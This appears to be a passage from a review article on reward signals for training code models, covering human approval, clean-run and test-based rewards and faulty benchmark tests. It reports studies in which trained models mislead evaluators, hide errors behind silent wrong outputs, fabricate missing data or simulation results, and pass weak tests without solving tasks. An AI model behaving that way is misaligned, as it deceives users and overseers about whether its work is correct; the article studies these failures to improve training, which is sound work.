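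After the model was trained, the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, but its programs were barely more likely to be correct. The students' judgements were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%, and they approved 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. Less effort doesn't explain the change, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten students became less accurate, although with so few people the average increase in errors is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

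The false positive rate can rise even when a model improves. For example, a model might write 100 wrong programs, 70 with mistakes that a reviewer would catch and 30 with mistakes that the reviewer would miss. If training turns half of the 70 into correct programs, the reviewer still approves 30 wrong programs, but out of 65 instead of 100, so the false positive rate rises from 30% to 46%. This can't explain Wen and colleagues' result, because they calculated the rate only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. On those problems, training had replaced wrong programs with other wrong programs that people were more likely to approve.

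Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen. They also had fewer helper functions, more complex control flow, and fewer of the risky expressions that evaluators look for first, such as those that read past the end of a list.

In one example, the earlier program put its main logic in a short function called `check`, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The later program had no helper functions, and its nested loops and conditions were so tangled that evaluators gave up on following it and wrote tests instead. It passed all of their tests, and they accepted it but not the earlier program. On the problem's full test set, however, the later program passed only 26.8% of the tests, while the earlier one passed 58.3%.

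Wen and colleagues also did a control run that rewarded a program only if it passed every test for the problem. They had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 problems. This time correctness rose, approval and the false positive rate increased much less than with the two-test reward, and the evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. The weak two-test reward therefore seems to have caused much of the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

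### How far the experiment supports the claim

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the experiment's code cut off long inputs. In about 30% to 35% of the programming tasks, the model didn't see the whole prompt, so it may have lacked information needed to solve the task correctly. The code also limited the model's output to 384 tokens. Chandna et al. argue that this limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to read.

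This is a serious objection to the readability findings, because a cap on length could by itself produce shorter, less modular code. It is less convincing as an explanation for the whole result. Most prompts were complete, and if the control run used the same limits, as seems likely, the limits alone can't explain the difference between the two rewards. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming experiment, so the size of the effect without truncation is unknown.

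Chandna and colleagues' failed replication concerns a different experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The truncation was far worse there, with 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacking the information needed to find the right answer. The reward model didn't receive the story, so it could score only whether an argument sounded plausible. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the two reward models used for that task and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

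In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the model on a very weak test suite that stood in for people, rather than on anyone's actual approval. The people who then judged the results also relied on a few simple tests. A model can learn to satisfy simple tests without learning anything about human psychology, and programs that pass two simple tests will often pass a third. The experiment is therefore at least as much a warning about weak tests as about approval.

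Passing two easy tests was a fairly good substitute for the evaluators' judgements, though. It had a correlation of 0.59 with them, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Passing the full set of tests had a correlation of only 0.49, so people's approval matched passing two easy tests more closely than it matched correctness.

Training on real approval could still turn out differently. Reviewers may reject a program because they can't follow it, whereas the two-test reward never penalised unreadable code. Training on real approval might therefore produce wrong programs that are tidy and well explained. Product users also spend far less than ten minutes on most suggestions, but unlike the students, they know the project the code is for.

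Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in standard RLHF, where developers pay people to compare outputs. They regard feedback from a product's own users as importantly different, and say that models in real products have already learned to mislead people because of it. Accepting code in an editor is this kind of user feedback.

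### How often people approve faulty code

Approval is a poor reward if people often accept wrong code, even without any change in the model. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) measured how often people do this with assertions, which are lines that stop a program with an error if a stated condition is false. In the study, 86 Python programmers read a function and an AI-written assertion about its result, then judged whether the assertion was right.

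One of the functions returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion for it looks plausible but requires the function to keep repeats from the first list. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it requires [1, 1], so the correct answer, [1], fails.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. They were equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. If a reward had the same error rates and half of the assertions were correct, then by the formula from the first section, 0.5 × 0.74 = 37% of all assertions would be correct and approved, and 0.5 × 0.51 = 25.5% would be wrong and approved. Only 59% of the approved assertions would be correct, not much better than the original 50%.

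Explanations didn't help overall. Inaccurate or incomplete ones raised the programmers' average confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 when there was no explanation, and the programmers were less likely to judge accurately with them than with good explanations. Coding agents usually describe their changes, so if they are rewarded for approval, a reassuring description can lead to a reward for incorrect code.

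People also overlook faults in larger programs that appear to work. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail inbox count with the user's permission. The researchers told the developers that their solutions would be checked for security as well as function.

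On the harder Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers who used Copilot got their programs to work, compared with 10 of the 22 who worked without it. But none of the solutions to either task was fully secure. For example, every program for the first task could connect to the server, but none checked that the server's certificate carried the right name. An attacker with a certificate for a different site could therefore intercept the connection, and the program would still appear to work normally to an ordinary user.

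Few of the developers realised that their code was insecure. Among those who used Copilot, only one on the connection task and two on the Gmail task said that their solution was insecure, compared with three and five among those without it. The difference isn't statistically significant. People working without Copilot made much the same mistakes, so the study doesn't show that Copilot made code less secure. But the developers' satisfaction with working code was a poor guide to its security, so rewarding that satisfaction would reward insecure programs.

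Copilot could fix some of the faults when asked. In the surviving chat sessions, Mousavi and colleagues added a request to improve the code according to security best practice. Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 programs that used or allowed outdated encryption, and 42% of those that didn't check the server's name. Only two developers had deliberately raised security with it themselves. A reward based on the developers' approval would have done little to train the model to make these fixes unasked.

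Mousavi and colleagues summarise earlier security experiments, which had mixed results. In one with 47 students and professionals, those using an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. In another, with 58 students, those using an assistant produced at most 10% more critical security bugs. In a third, with 25 participants, those using an assistant wrote more secure code on the more complex problems. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes a test with 30 professionals, in which those using a poisoned tool (one that someone had tampered with) were more likely to write insecure code.

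Almost all developers who use AI coding tools seem to have accepted a bug at some point. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 116 professional developers in Bangladesh, 99.1% of whom had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Nearly as many (93.1%) agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards. These figures don't measure how often such things happen, because one bad suggestion in a year would be enough for a yes. Developers who read code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs, so a company could in principle give their approvals more weight if it could identify them.

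Approval by a project's maintainers is a stricter signal than a user pressing Tab to accept a suggestion, but it doesn't guarantee good code either. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a study of bug fixes by coding agents, found that higher acceptance rates didn't consistently go with better code after the merge.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In a well-documented case from ordinary conversation, user feedback made a deployed model worse. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as pursuing human approval, often through excessive flattery or agreement, at the expense of better answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company acknowledged that such behaviour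 could endanger people's mental health or encourage risky actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considered this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the user ratings probably amplified the shift, though the company didn't isolate their effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

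OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. If training has taught a model to win approval it doesn't deserve, any A/B test that measures approval will show that as an improvement.

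OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The company has since promised to block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It could act quickly because flattery, unlike a missing security check, is easy to notice once millions of people encounter it.

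## Running without an error as a reward

Software can automatically check whether code parses (follows the grammar of its language), compiles (translates into a form the machine can run) or runs to the end without an error. These checks don't require any information about what the code is for, so they are attractive when there are no tests to run or users to ask.

They are also very easy to pass. All four median programs from the first section parse, including D, because a misspelled name is still valid syntax. Running them rules out only D, because C has the same mistake but runs without an error.

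Some early systems rewarded code just for compiling. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bases its reward on tests where they exist, and otherwise gives a program +1 if it compiles and −1 if it doesn't. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023) uses the same +1 and −1 for compilation. An empty function compiles, so a model could earn this reward without attempting the task. The second system therefore adds a discriminator, a model that penalises code unrelated to the request. The first also rewards structural similarity to a reference solution, as Masud and colleagues explain.

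A clean run proves more in some programming languages than in others. Python stops with an error if a program reads past the end of a list, whereas a C program may read whatever is next in memory and carry on. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyses 86,726 compilation and runtime errors in code from seven models, written in four languages. Missing boundary checks and weak input handling came up repeatedly. Some languages caught these faults at run time while others failed silently, so a program can earn the reward in one language despite a mistake that would lose it in another.

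### CodeRL's graded reward

An influential early design gave partial credit for getting as far as running. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, trained a code model on programming problems with tests and scored each program by how far it got:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | −1.0 |
| Crashes when run on the tests | −0.6 |
| Runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| Passes every test | +1.0 |

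The scale seems sensible, since a program that runs and gives a wrong answer is often closer to a solution than one that doesn't compile, but it can also reward changes that don't improve a program. Program D crashes and so gets −0.6. Wrapping its body in a `try` block and returning 0 on any error turns it into program C. On the test that expects 2 for [3, 1, 2], C runs and gives the wrong answer, so it gets −0.3. The reward has gone up by 0.3, although the program is no closer to finding a median and the error that showed what was wrong is now hidden.

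Both scores are negative, but training can still make program C more probable because CodeRL subtracts a baseline program's reward from each sampled program's reward. The model produces the baseline by always choosing its most probable next token. The sign of the difference determines whether the sampled program becomes more or less probable. If the baseline crashes, the difference for C is −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so C becomes more probable. If the baseline passes all the tests, the difference is −1.3 for C and −1.6 for D, so both become less probable.

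Le and colleagues wanted the model to learn from imperfect programs that beat the baseline, and this helped. The variant that used raw rewards without a baseline did worst of those they compared, which they attributed to its heavy penalties for every incorrect program. Partial credit can therefore help a model learn to pass tests, even though it also rewards hiding errors.

The same thing happens with the group average from the first section. Suppose the model writes sixteen programs for a hard task, of which twelve crash and four catch the error and return a dummy value. The average reward is −0.525, so each program that hides its error gets an advantage of +0.225 and each one that crashes gets −0.075. If four of the crashing programs passed the tests instead, the average would rise to −0.125, and each program that hides its error would get an advantage of −0.175. So the graded scale encourages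 hiding errors mainly on tasks that the model can't yet solve. A reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise doesn't have this problem, because C and D both get 0.

Many models already write such handlers occasionally, because the human code they learned from is full of them, so training has something to reinforce.

### Five rewards compared

Ouyang and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with each of five rewards separately. The rewards measured whether code could be extracted from the output, whether the code parsed, how similar it was to a reference solution, how it scored on a static checker, and what share of tests it passed. Only the last requires running the code. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, generate code from left to right, as most language models do. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start with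 a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps.

These are the shares of problems that the models solved on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks:

| Model | Before training | Parsing | Static checker | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.884 | 0.896 | 0.854 | 0.915 |
| Seed-Coder | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.848 |
| DiffuCoder | 0.652 | 0.494 | 0.677 | 0.591 |
| Dream-Coder | 0.701 | 0.665 | 0.738 | 0.683 |

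After training that rewarded code just for parsing, DiffuCoder lost 26 of the 107 problems it had been able to solve. Qwen2.5-Coder gained two problems and Seed-Coder lost one, which could easily be chance. These two models probably changed little because they already wrote code that parsed nearly every time, so almost all of their code earned the same reward and they had little to learn from.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that DiffuCoder's collapse was reward hacking, but they didn't test this directly. Its HumanEval score also fell when they trained it on easier problems, to 0.591 with the easy set and 0.573 with the medium one, so the drop isn't specific to the hard set used for the main comparison. Rewarding passed tests also lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score, so some of the damage may come from applying this kind of reinforcement learning to this model, whatever the reward. Summing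 the rewards for extractable code and passed tests led to an even lower score of 0.476.

For static checking, Ouyang and colleagues used Pylint, which looks for undefined names, unreachable code, unused variables and poor style. They divided its score out of ten by ten to get the reward. Over four models and five benchmarks, static checking did surprisingly well, beating test-based training in twelve of the twenty comparisons, losing seven and tying one. It was also much faster for training the left-to-right models, since running tests roughly doubled their training time compared with the simplest rewards.

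The four median programs help to explain why such a check can be useful. Pylint can detect the misspelled name in both C and D without running either. It also warns about handlers that catch every kind of exception, like the one in C. A clean-run reward encourages that handler, so Pylint is the better check here. But Pylint doesn't flag how B picks the middle item, because B is a valid program for a slightly different task.

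The results give a hint of this limit. On MBPP+, which adds edge cases to the tests in MBPP, static checking did not beat test-based training for any of the four models. But the gaps were small and every training run used the same random seed, so differences of a few problems shouldn't be given much weight.

None of the five rewards was given for running without an error. Parsing is a weaker requirement than that and passing tests is a stronger one, so the comparison doesn't settle what a reward for error-free runs would do. The benchmarks also count both crashes and wrong answers as failures, so they can't show whether a reward turned one into the other.

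### The missing column

*AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*, published in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2026, is the best-known argument that training has replaced crashes with wrong answers. Jamie Twiss, who wrote it, runs Carrington Labs, which builds risk models for lenders. Twiss argues that newer models are more prone to silent failures, where code runs but gives wrong results.

Twiss wrote a short Python program that loads a table and adds 1 to a column called `index_value`. The table had no such column, so the program stopped with an error message. Twiss sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, asking them to fix it and return only the finished code. No change to the code could supply the missing data, so a good answer would explain this or at least help the user discover the problem.

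GPT-4 mostly exposed the problem. In three trials it explained that the column was probably missing, despite the instruction to return only code. In six it added a check that would raise an error or fill the new column with an error message, and in one it repeated the original code. GPT-4.1 printed the table's list of columns in nine of the ten trials, with a comment suggesting that the user check whether the column was there.

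GPT-5 made the program run every time. It took the number of each row and added 1 to that, which amounts to this:

```python
df['new_column'] = df.index + 1
```

If `index_value` was supposed to hold a price index for each month, for example, the new column holds 1, 2, 3 and so on instead. Sorting the table differently before saving it would give the same month a different value. The code doesn't crash, so the mistake may go unnoticed until somebody questions a result several steps later. Twiss also tried Anthropic's Claude models and saw a similar trend. Older models tended to give up, while newer ones sometimes solved the problem and sometimes hid it.

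The difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 is too consistent to be due to chance, but ten trials of one prompt provide very little evidence about how the models respond to other prompts. The column's name also matters, because tables in Python's pandas library have a built-in index, so someone who reads `index_value` could reasonably guess that the programmer meant the row number. A missing column called `income` would have no such obvious substitute.

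The instruction to return only code also made it harder to give an honest answer. GPT-4 sometimes gave one by ignoring that instruction. A newer model that follows instructions more strictly might look worse on this test for that reason alone, although GPT-4.1 put its warning in a code comment.

### Newer models on impossible tasks

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven later models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on a problem close to Twiss's. In each of its 33 research tasks, the only honest course was to admit that something was wrong. The models worked as agents with tools for running code and writing reports, and they could quit with an explanation at any time.

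In the tasks with missing data, all seven models made up data, differing only in whether they disclosed it. One task supplied a sensor data file with nine column headings and no rows. Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature figures for them, and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that weren't in the file.

Yang and colleagues then removed the wording that pressed the models to finish the task. Undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models generated synthetic data just as often. This supports the suspicion that Twiss's prompt was part of the reason the answers didn't disclose the fabrication. It also suggests that the prompt doesn't cause the models to fill gaps with synthetic data.

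The study had no older models for comparison, so it doesn't show that newer ones are worse. Claude committed outright misconduct in only one of the 33 tasks, GPT 5.2 in two, and Kimi 2.5 Pro in twelve. Several models behaved honestly in most situations, but handling missing data was one of their weaknesses.

Agents also invent results when their own code fails. In *PRBench* (2026), agents had to reproduce findings from physics papers. In several tasks, an agent wrote a plausible simulation, ran into errors or slow performance, and then filled the required output files with hardcoded values, fitted curves or results from a much simpler formula. The files had the right format, so it was hard to tell from them alone that the simulation hadn't produced the numbers.

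Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) ran a broader test in *Refusing the Impossible*, using 270 impossible programming requests. Some asked for an algorithm that would break a mathematical limit, and others for a software package that doesn't exist. Seventeen open-weight models fabricated something in 54% of their responses and correctly refused in 31%. Individual models' fabrication rates ranged from 23% to 90%. The models were rarely too cautious, since only one of 1,547 responses to similar but solvable requests was a wrongful refusal.

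On requests that were impossible in theory, the fabrication rate fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. For nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. These figures compare models by size rather than age, but they fit poorly with the idea that models generally become less reliable as they become more capable.

Presenting a task as routine work instead of as a question raised the fabrication rate by 21 percentage points. Sixteen of the seventeen models treated `dotenv-vault-lite`, an invented JavaScript package, as real when someone on a deadline wanted to use it. One of them gave the command to install it, examples of its options and a security tip.

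About 43% of the fabrications would compile and run, and were wrong only in their comments or explanations. A reward for running without an error would reinforce these. But code that loads a nonexistent package normally crashes at once, so the same reward would train a model not to write it. Even the largest models wrote such code most of the time, so fabrication can evidently persist without a reward for clean runs, or despite one.

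### Swallowed exceptions in AI-written code

If training favours programs that hide their errors, ordinary code should show signs of it. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) looked for these signs with a scanner that applies fixed rules to source files. The scanner flags handlers that catch an exception and do nothing useful with it, functions that report success after a failure, and similar patterns.

Parris compared 955 files from pull requests by coding agents with 955 files attributed to humans, matched by language and size. The scanner reported 0.435 serious findings per file for the agents and 0.242 for the humans, a ratio of 1.8. The agents' files had more in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript alike. The difference was concentrated in exception handling, with 263 findings in the agents' files and 185 in the human ones. Human code did worse on unsupervised background tasks, and the two were about equal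 on several other checks, including fallback values scattered through the code, so the scanner doesn't seem to flag AI code more across the board.

An earlier comparison by Parris, with 300 files on each side, found no real difference in Python. The larger study is better designed, but it is still observational. Agents may get different work than humans do, such as code that calls unreliable outside services, where catching errors is normal. The scanner can't distinguish an intended fallback from a careless one or identify who wrote a particular line in a file. Parris also designed the scanner's rules around the patterns he expected to find.

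Gaps in testing may help explain why such code survives. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Moran (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents. Only 49.6% of the pull requests that changed code under test also changed the tests. Error-handling code was the most consistently neglected, with tests missing up to 86% of it in Java and 81% in Python. If no test triggers an error handler, it can return anything without affecting the test results.

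Reviewing the code with another model may not help much. Parris had a language model check some of the same files as the scanner, and in two of them it passed all fifteen checks that the scanner had failed. Some of the scanner's findings may have been false alarms, so the model may have missed fewer real problems than this suggests. But *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) also found that tests and model-based review were not enough to detect what it calls silent failures, which are repairs that pass their tests but leave or create a security flaw. These occurred in 170 of 1,030 agent runs.

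None of these studies compares a model before and after training that rewards code for running without an error. People have long written sloppy exception handling too, so a model could learn it by imitation. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) lists overly broad exception handlers among the bugs in AI-written Java, and suggests that a model may write them because it cannot tell from its training data what a library's exceptions are for.

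### Twiss's explanation

Twiss calls his explanation an educated guess and claims no inside knowledge. He believes older models learned mainly by imitating existing code, and that companies then began to treat users' behaviour as training data. In his account, a suggestion was favoured if it ran and the user accepted it. As more inexperienced programmers started using the tools, they accepted more bad code, and the models learned to write code that users would accept, even if this meant removing safety checks or inventing data.

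Parris independently proposes nearly the same mechanism, called the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people who rate code punish a crash more than a wrong result, so training steers the model away from visible failure. This is consistent with the CodeRL arithmetic and with the error-hiding agent in Lang and colleagues' analysis. The mechanism is plausible, but a second author proposing it doesn't make it better tested.

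A clean-run reward can't explain the missing-column result by itself. GPT-4.1's code, which prints the list of columns, also runs without an error, so it would get the same reward as GPT-5's. Only answers that raise an error or contain no program would miss the reward. Training would favour the row numbers over the list of columns only if there were a second signal, such as approval from a user who wanted a finished program and didn't check the values. Twiss includes user acceptance in his account, and Cursor has documented rewards of this kind for its own models. Nothing comparable is public about GPT-5.

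Training on tests could produce the same behaviour without any users. Developers choose tasks that have a solution, since otherwise the tests would have nothing to confirm. On these tasks, replying that the job can't be done always scores 0. A wrong guess also scores 0, but guesses are occasionally right, so the model learns to guess and gets no practice in recognising when it should stop. Yang and colleagues similarly blame training that rewards models for producing outputs and never for withholding them. This explanation requires fewer assumptions than Twiss's, because test-based training is common and well documented, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it either.

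An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train copies of one model with different rewards: error-free runs, user approval, passed tests on solvable tasks, and passed tests on a mix of solvable and impossible tasks. They would give every copy a range of tasks with missing data and count how often it invents a substitute. Parris suggests a simpler version, comparing a base model with the same model after training on human feedback. Wen and colleagues' experiment with student programmers is the closest existing evidence, but it rewarded passing two easy tests, which is a stricter requirement than running without an error.

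As a remedy, Twiss wants companies to invest in better data, perhaps by paying experts to label AI-generated code. An expert who knew what the column was for would reject the row numbers. But labels on ordinary, solvable tasks would do little to teach a model when to refuse, even if every label were right. The training set also needs tasks that can't be done, and the model should be rewarded for saying so.

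Such tasks don't always require an expert. Someone who deletes a column from a table knows it is missing, and can write a grader that rewards a program for reporting the gap and penalises one that makes up the missing data. Dasu and colleagues attached a note to each request explaining why it was impossible, and used a language model to judge the responses against it. On 138 responses that people had also labelled, the judge recognised 93% of the fabrications and all of the refusals. Their solvable requests, each a small edit of an impossible one, would be just as important in training, because without them a model could get the maximum reward by refusing everything.

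## Passing tests as a reward

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer, so it can catch program C, the median function that suppresses its own error and returns 0. But someone has to supply the right answers for the thousands of tasks that training needs.

### Where tasks and tests come from

Programming contests are a convenient source of training problems because they state exactly which inputs are allowed, and contestants have already submitted plenty of correct solutions. But most contest sites keep their tests secret, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *CodeContests+*, so the builders of training sets have to make their own. They can submit a program to the site for a verdict, but according to *HARDTESTGEN* this is far too slow to supply rewards during training.

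Past pull requests provide more realistic tasks. A GitHub project often records an issue (a bug report or feature request), the change that resolved it, and the tests that came with it. A task builder rewinds the project to just before the change, gives the agent the issue and keeps the tests hidden. SWE-bench introduced this method for benchmarks, and SWE-Gym, a training set of 2,438 tasks, also uses it.

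Builders can also damage a working project on purpose. They may insert a bug, as in the training set SWE-smith, so that the correct fix is to undo it. Or they may delete a feature, ask the agent to write it again, and grade the result with the feature's existing tests. Language models can also write tests, and in some training sets a model wrote all the problems, solutions and tests.

### How a repository task is graded

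Each task in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, includes a container image, a packaged copy of the project and the software it needs. The agent works inside a container started from this image, isolated from other attempts and from the host machine. When the agent finishes, a grading program undoes any changes to the tests, so the agent can't pass by editing them. The program then adds the hidden tests, runs them and reads the results from the output.

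The hidden tests are either fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the original code and must pass after the change, or pass-to-pass tests, which already pass and must continue to pass. Suppose a project contains program B, the median function that is wrong for lists of even length, and an issue reports the fault. The test that [1, 3, 2, 5] gives 2.5 is fail-to-pass, and the test that [3, 1, 2] gives 2 is pass-to-pass. A careless patch might average two neighbouring items whatever the length of the list. It would pass the first test but return 1.5 on the second, so it would receive no reward.

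The container also has to prevent the agent from finding the real fix in the project's version history or downloading it. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 60 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks with the history and the internet available, and it looked up the answer in 19 of them. When they blocked both, it never looked up the answer, and its success rate was 50% instead of 65%. They also block both during training.

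Mistakes in the setup can make correct code fail. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that known-correct patches failed on 23 of 50 SWE-bench tasks when run with the researchers' own test runner. In nine cases, the runner used the wrong command for the project. Running a large project's tests also takes a lot of time and computation. Masud and colleagues describe a system, SWE-RL, that instead rewards similarity to the reference patch. This takes little computation, but it penalises correct fixes that are written differently from the reference.

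### All or nothing, or partial credit

With the usual all-or-nothing reward, the policy learns nothing from a hard task when every program in the group fails. Rewarding the share of tests passed would avoid this, but it can reinforce wrong programs.

On the two median tests above, program A passes both, B passes one, and C and D pass neither, so their rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The average is 0.375, which gives B an advantage of +0.125. Training therefore makes B more probable, even though the group contains a correct program.

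Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) give less partial credit in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*. A program earns 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the fraction it passes. Program B now gets 0.05 and the group's average is 0.2375, so B's advantage is −0.19. If the group contains only B, C and D, the average is −0.05 and B's advantage is +0.10. In this example, training favours B only when the group has no correct program.

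Partial credit is meant to compensate for generated tests that are wrong and reject correct programs. It doesn't help these programs much, since one that fails a single bad test out of 200 receives a reward of about 0.1 instead of 1.1. In the paper's experiment, partial credit raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, from 67.84 to 68.39. It made almost no difference on a second benchmark.

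Commercial systems add rewards for other qualities. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that depends on correctness, succinctness and good engineering practice, with a penalty for long runs. Cursor doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If sixteen attempts are all correct and differ only by a hundredth of a point for style, dividing would make that difference count as much as the difference between passing and failing.

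### Faulty tests

Task builders usually check only that the reference fix passes the hidden tests and the original code fails them. This shows that the reward is attainable, but other correct fixes may still fail the tests, and incorrect fixes may pass them.

Overly strict tests reject correct code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a SWE-Gym task in which the issue asks for a deprecation warning without giving its wording. A hidden test, however, requires the exact sentence the project's developers wrote. In one training group, all eight attempts added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because of the wording. Training on this group teaches the model to reproduce the sentence, which is no better for users than the other wordings.

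Wrong code can pass tests that check too little. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found two tasks whose tests covered only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch could earn the full reward without addressing the issue it was meant to fix.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the 731). Experienced software engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, with five engineers per task, and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

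Low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers. The other faults were overly strict tests, prompts that omitted a requirement, and misleading prompts, all of which can make reasonable code fail. OpenAI may have undercounted low-coverage tests, because nobody reviewed the tasks that passed the filter. A wrong pass is also harder to notice than a wrong failure, because it leaves no failed test to investigate.

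SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of 500 tasks, was itself the result of an audit. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), 93 annotators examined 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for unfair tests, but they looked only for tests that reject valid patches and missed many of those. OpenAI later examined 138 hard tasks that had passed the audit and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

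Rajan looked for the opposite fault in 49 of the tasks by having a language model write patches that passed the tests without solving the issue. The first version of the paper reported that such patches passed on 28.6% of the tasks. Rajan later compared the patches with the reference fixes and found that the model had written the correct fix on three tasks. The corrected figure is 22.4%, though a stronger model raised it to 57.8%. In R2E-Gym, a training set, such patches passed on between two and four of 16 tasks, a sample too small for a useful percentage.

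A patch can behave differently from the reference and still be correct. If we count only differences on inputs that the issue describes, the SWE-bench Verified figures fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. The sample comes from only two projects, and the attacking model saw part of the reference fix, which a model in training would not see.

These rates are for a model that is trying to fool the tests. Wrong code seems to earn rewards less often when the model is trying to solve the task. Rajan checked 873 patches that had passed their tests, taken from the SWE-smith data used to fine-tune an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference on a case described in the issue. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong, including one that loaded only 400 of a program's 589 lexers (components that split code into tokens). The corresponding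 share judged wrong in R2E-Gym's training data was 5.4%.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues found much higher error rates when they audited SWE-Gym. They used two language models to judge every requirement in the fail-to-pass tests, then to write alternative fixes that followed the issue but differed in the suspect detail. They counted an error only if the tests rejected such a fix. By this standard, the tests reject correct code in 55% of 2,001 tasks. Of 1,854 patches that had passed, the researchers classed 26.1% as wrong because each broke something that had worked before, and a further 37.3% as undetermined.

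The 26.1% isn't directly comparable with Rajan's 6.9%. Rajan counted only mistakes on cases that the issue describes, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues counted damage to any existing behaviour. They also counted identical patches once, which probably lowers the share of correct ones, since models are likely to repeat a correct fix more often than a particular mistake. Two of the researchers judged a sample themselves without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 33 of 45 findings that a test demanded something the issue left open. Of 15 findings that a patch was wrong, one researcher agreed with 10 and the other with 12. The true rates may therefore be somewhat lower, but both kinds of error are clearly common.

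Even perfect tests would cover only what a program does, and maintainers refuse some patches that pass because of how they are written.

### Ways to strengthen a test suite

EvalPlus showed in 2023 that HumanEval and MBPP had too few tests to catch many wrong programs. It added inputs by altering existing ones. Wang and colleagues explain that this method works badly for contest problems with complicated rules, because altered inputs often break them. For example, if a problem asks for an order in which each task comes after those it depends on, an input with circular dependencies has no right answer, and a correct program may fail on it.

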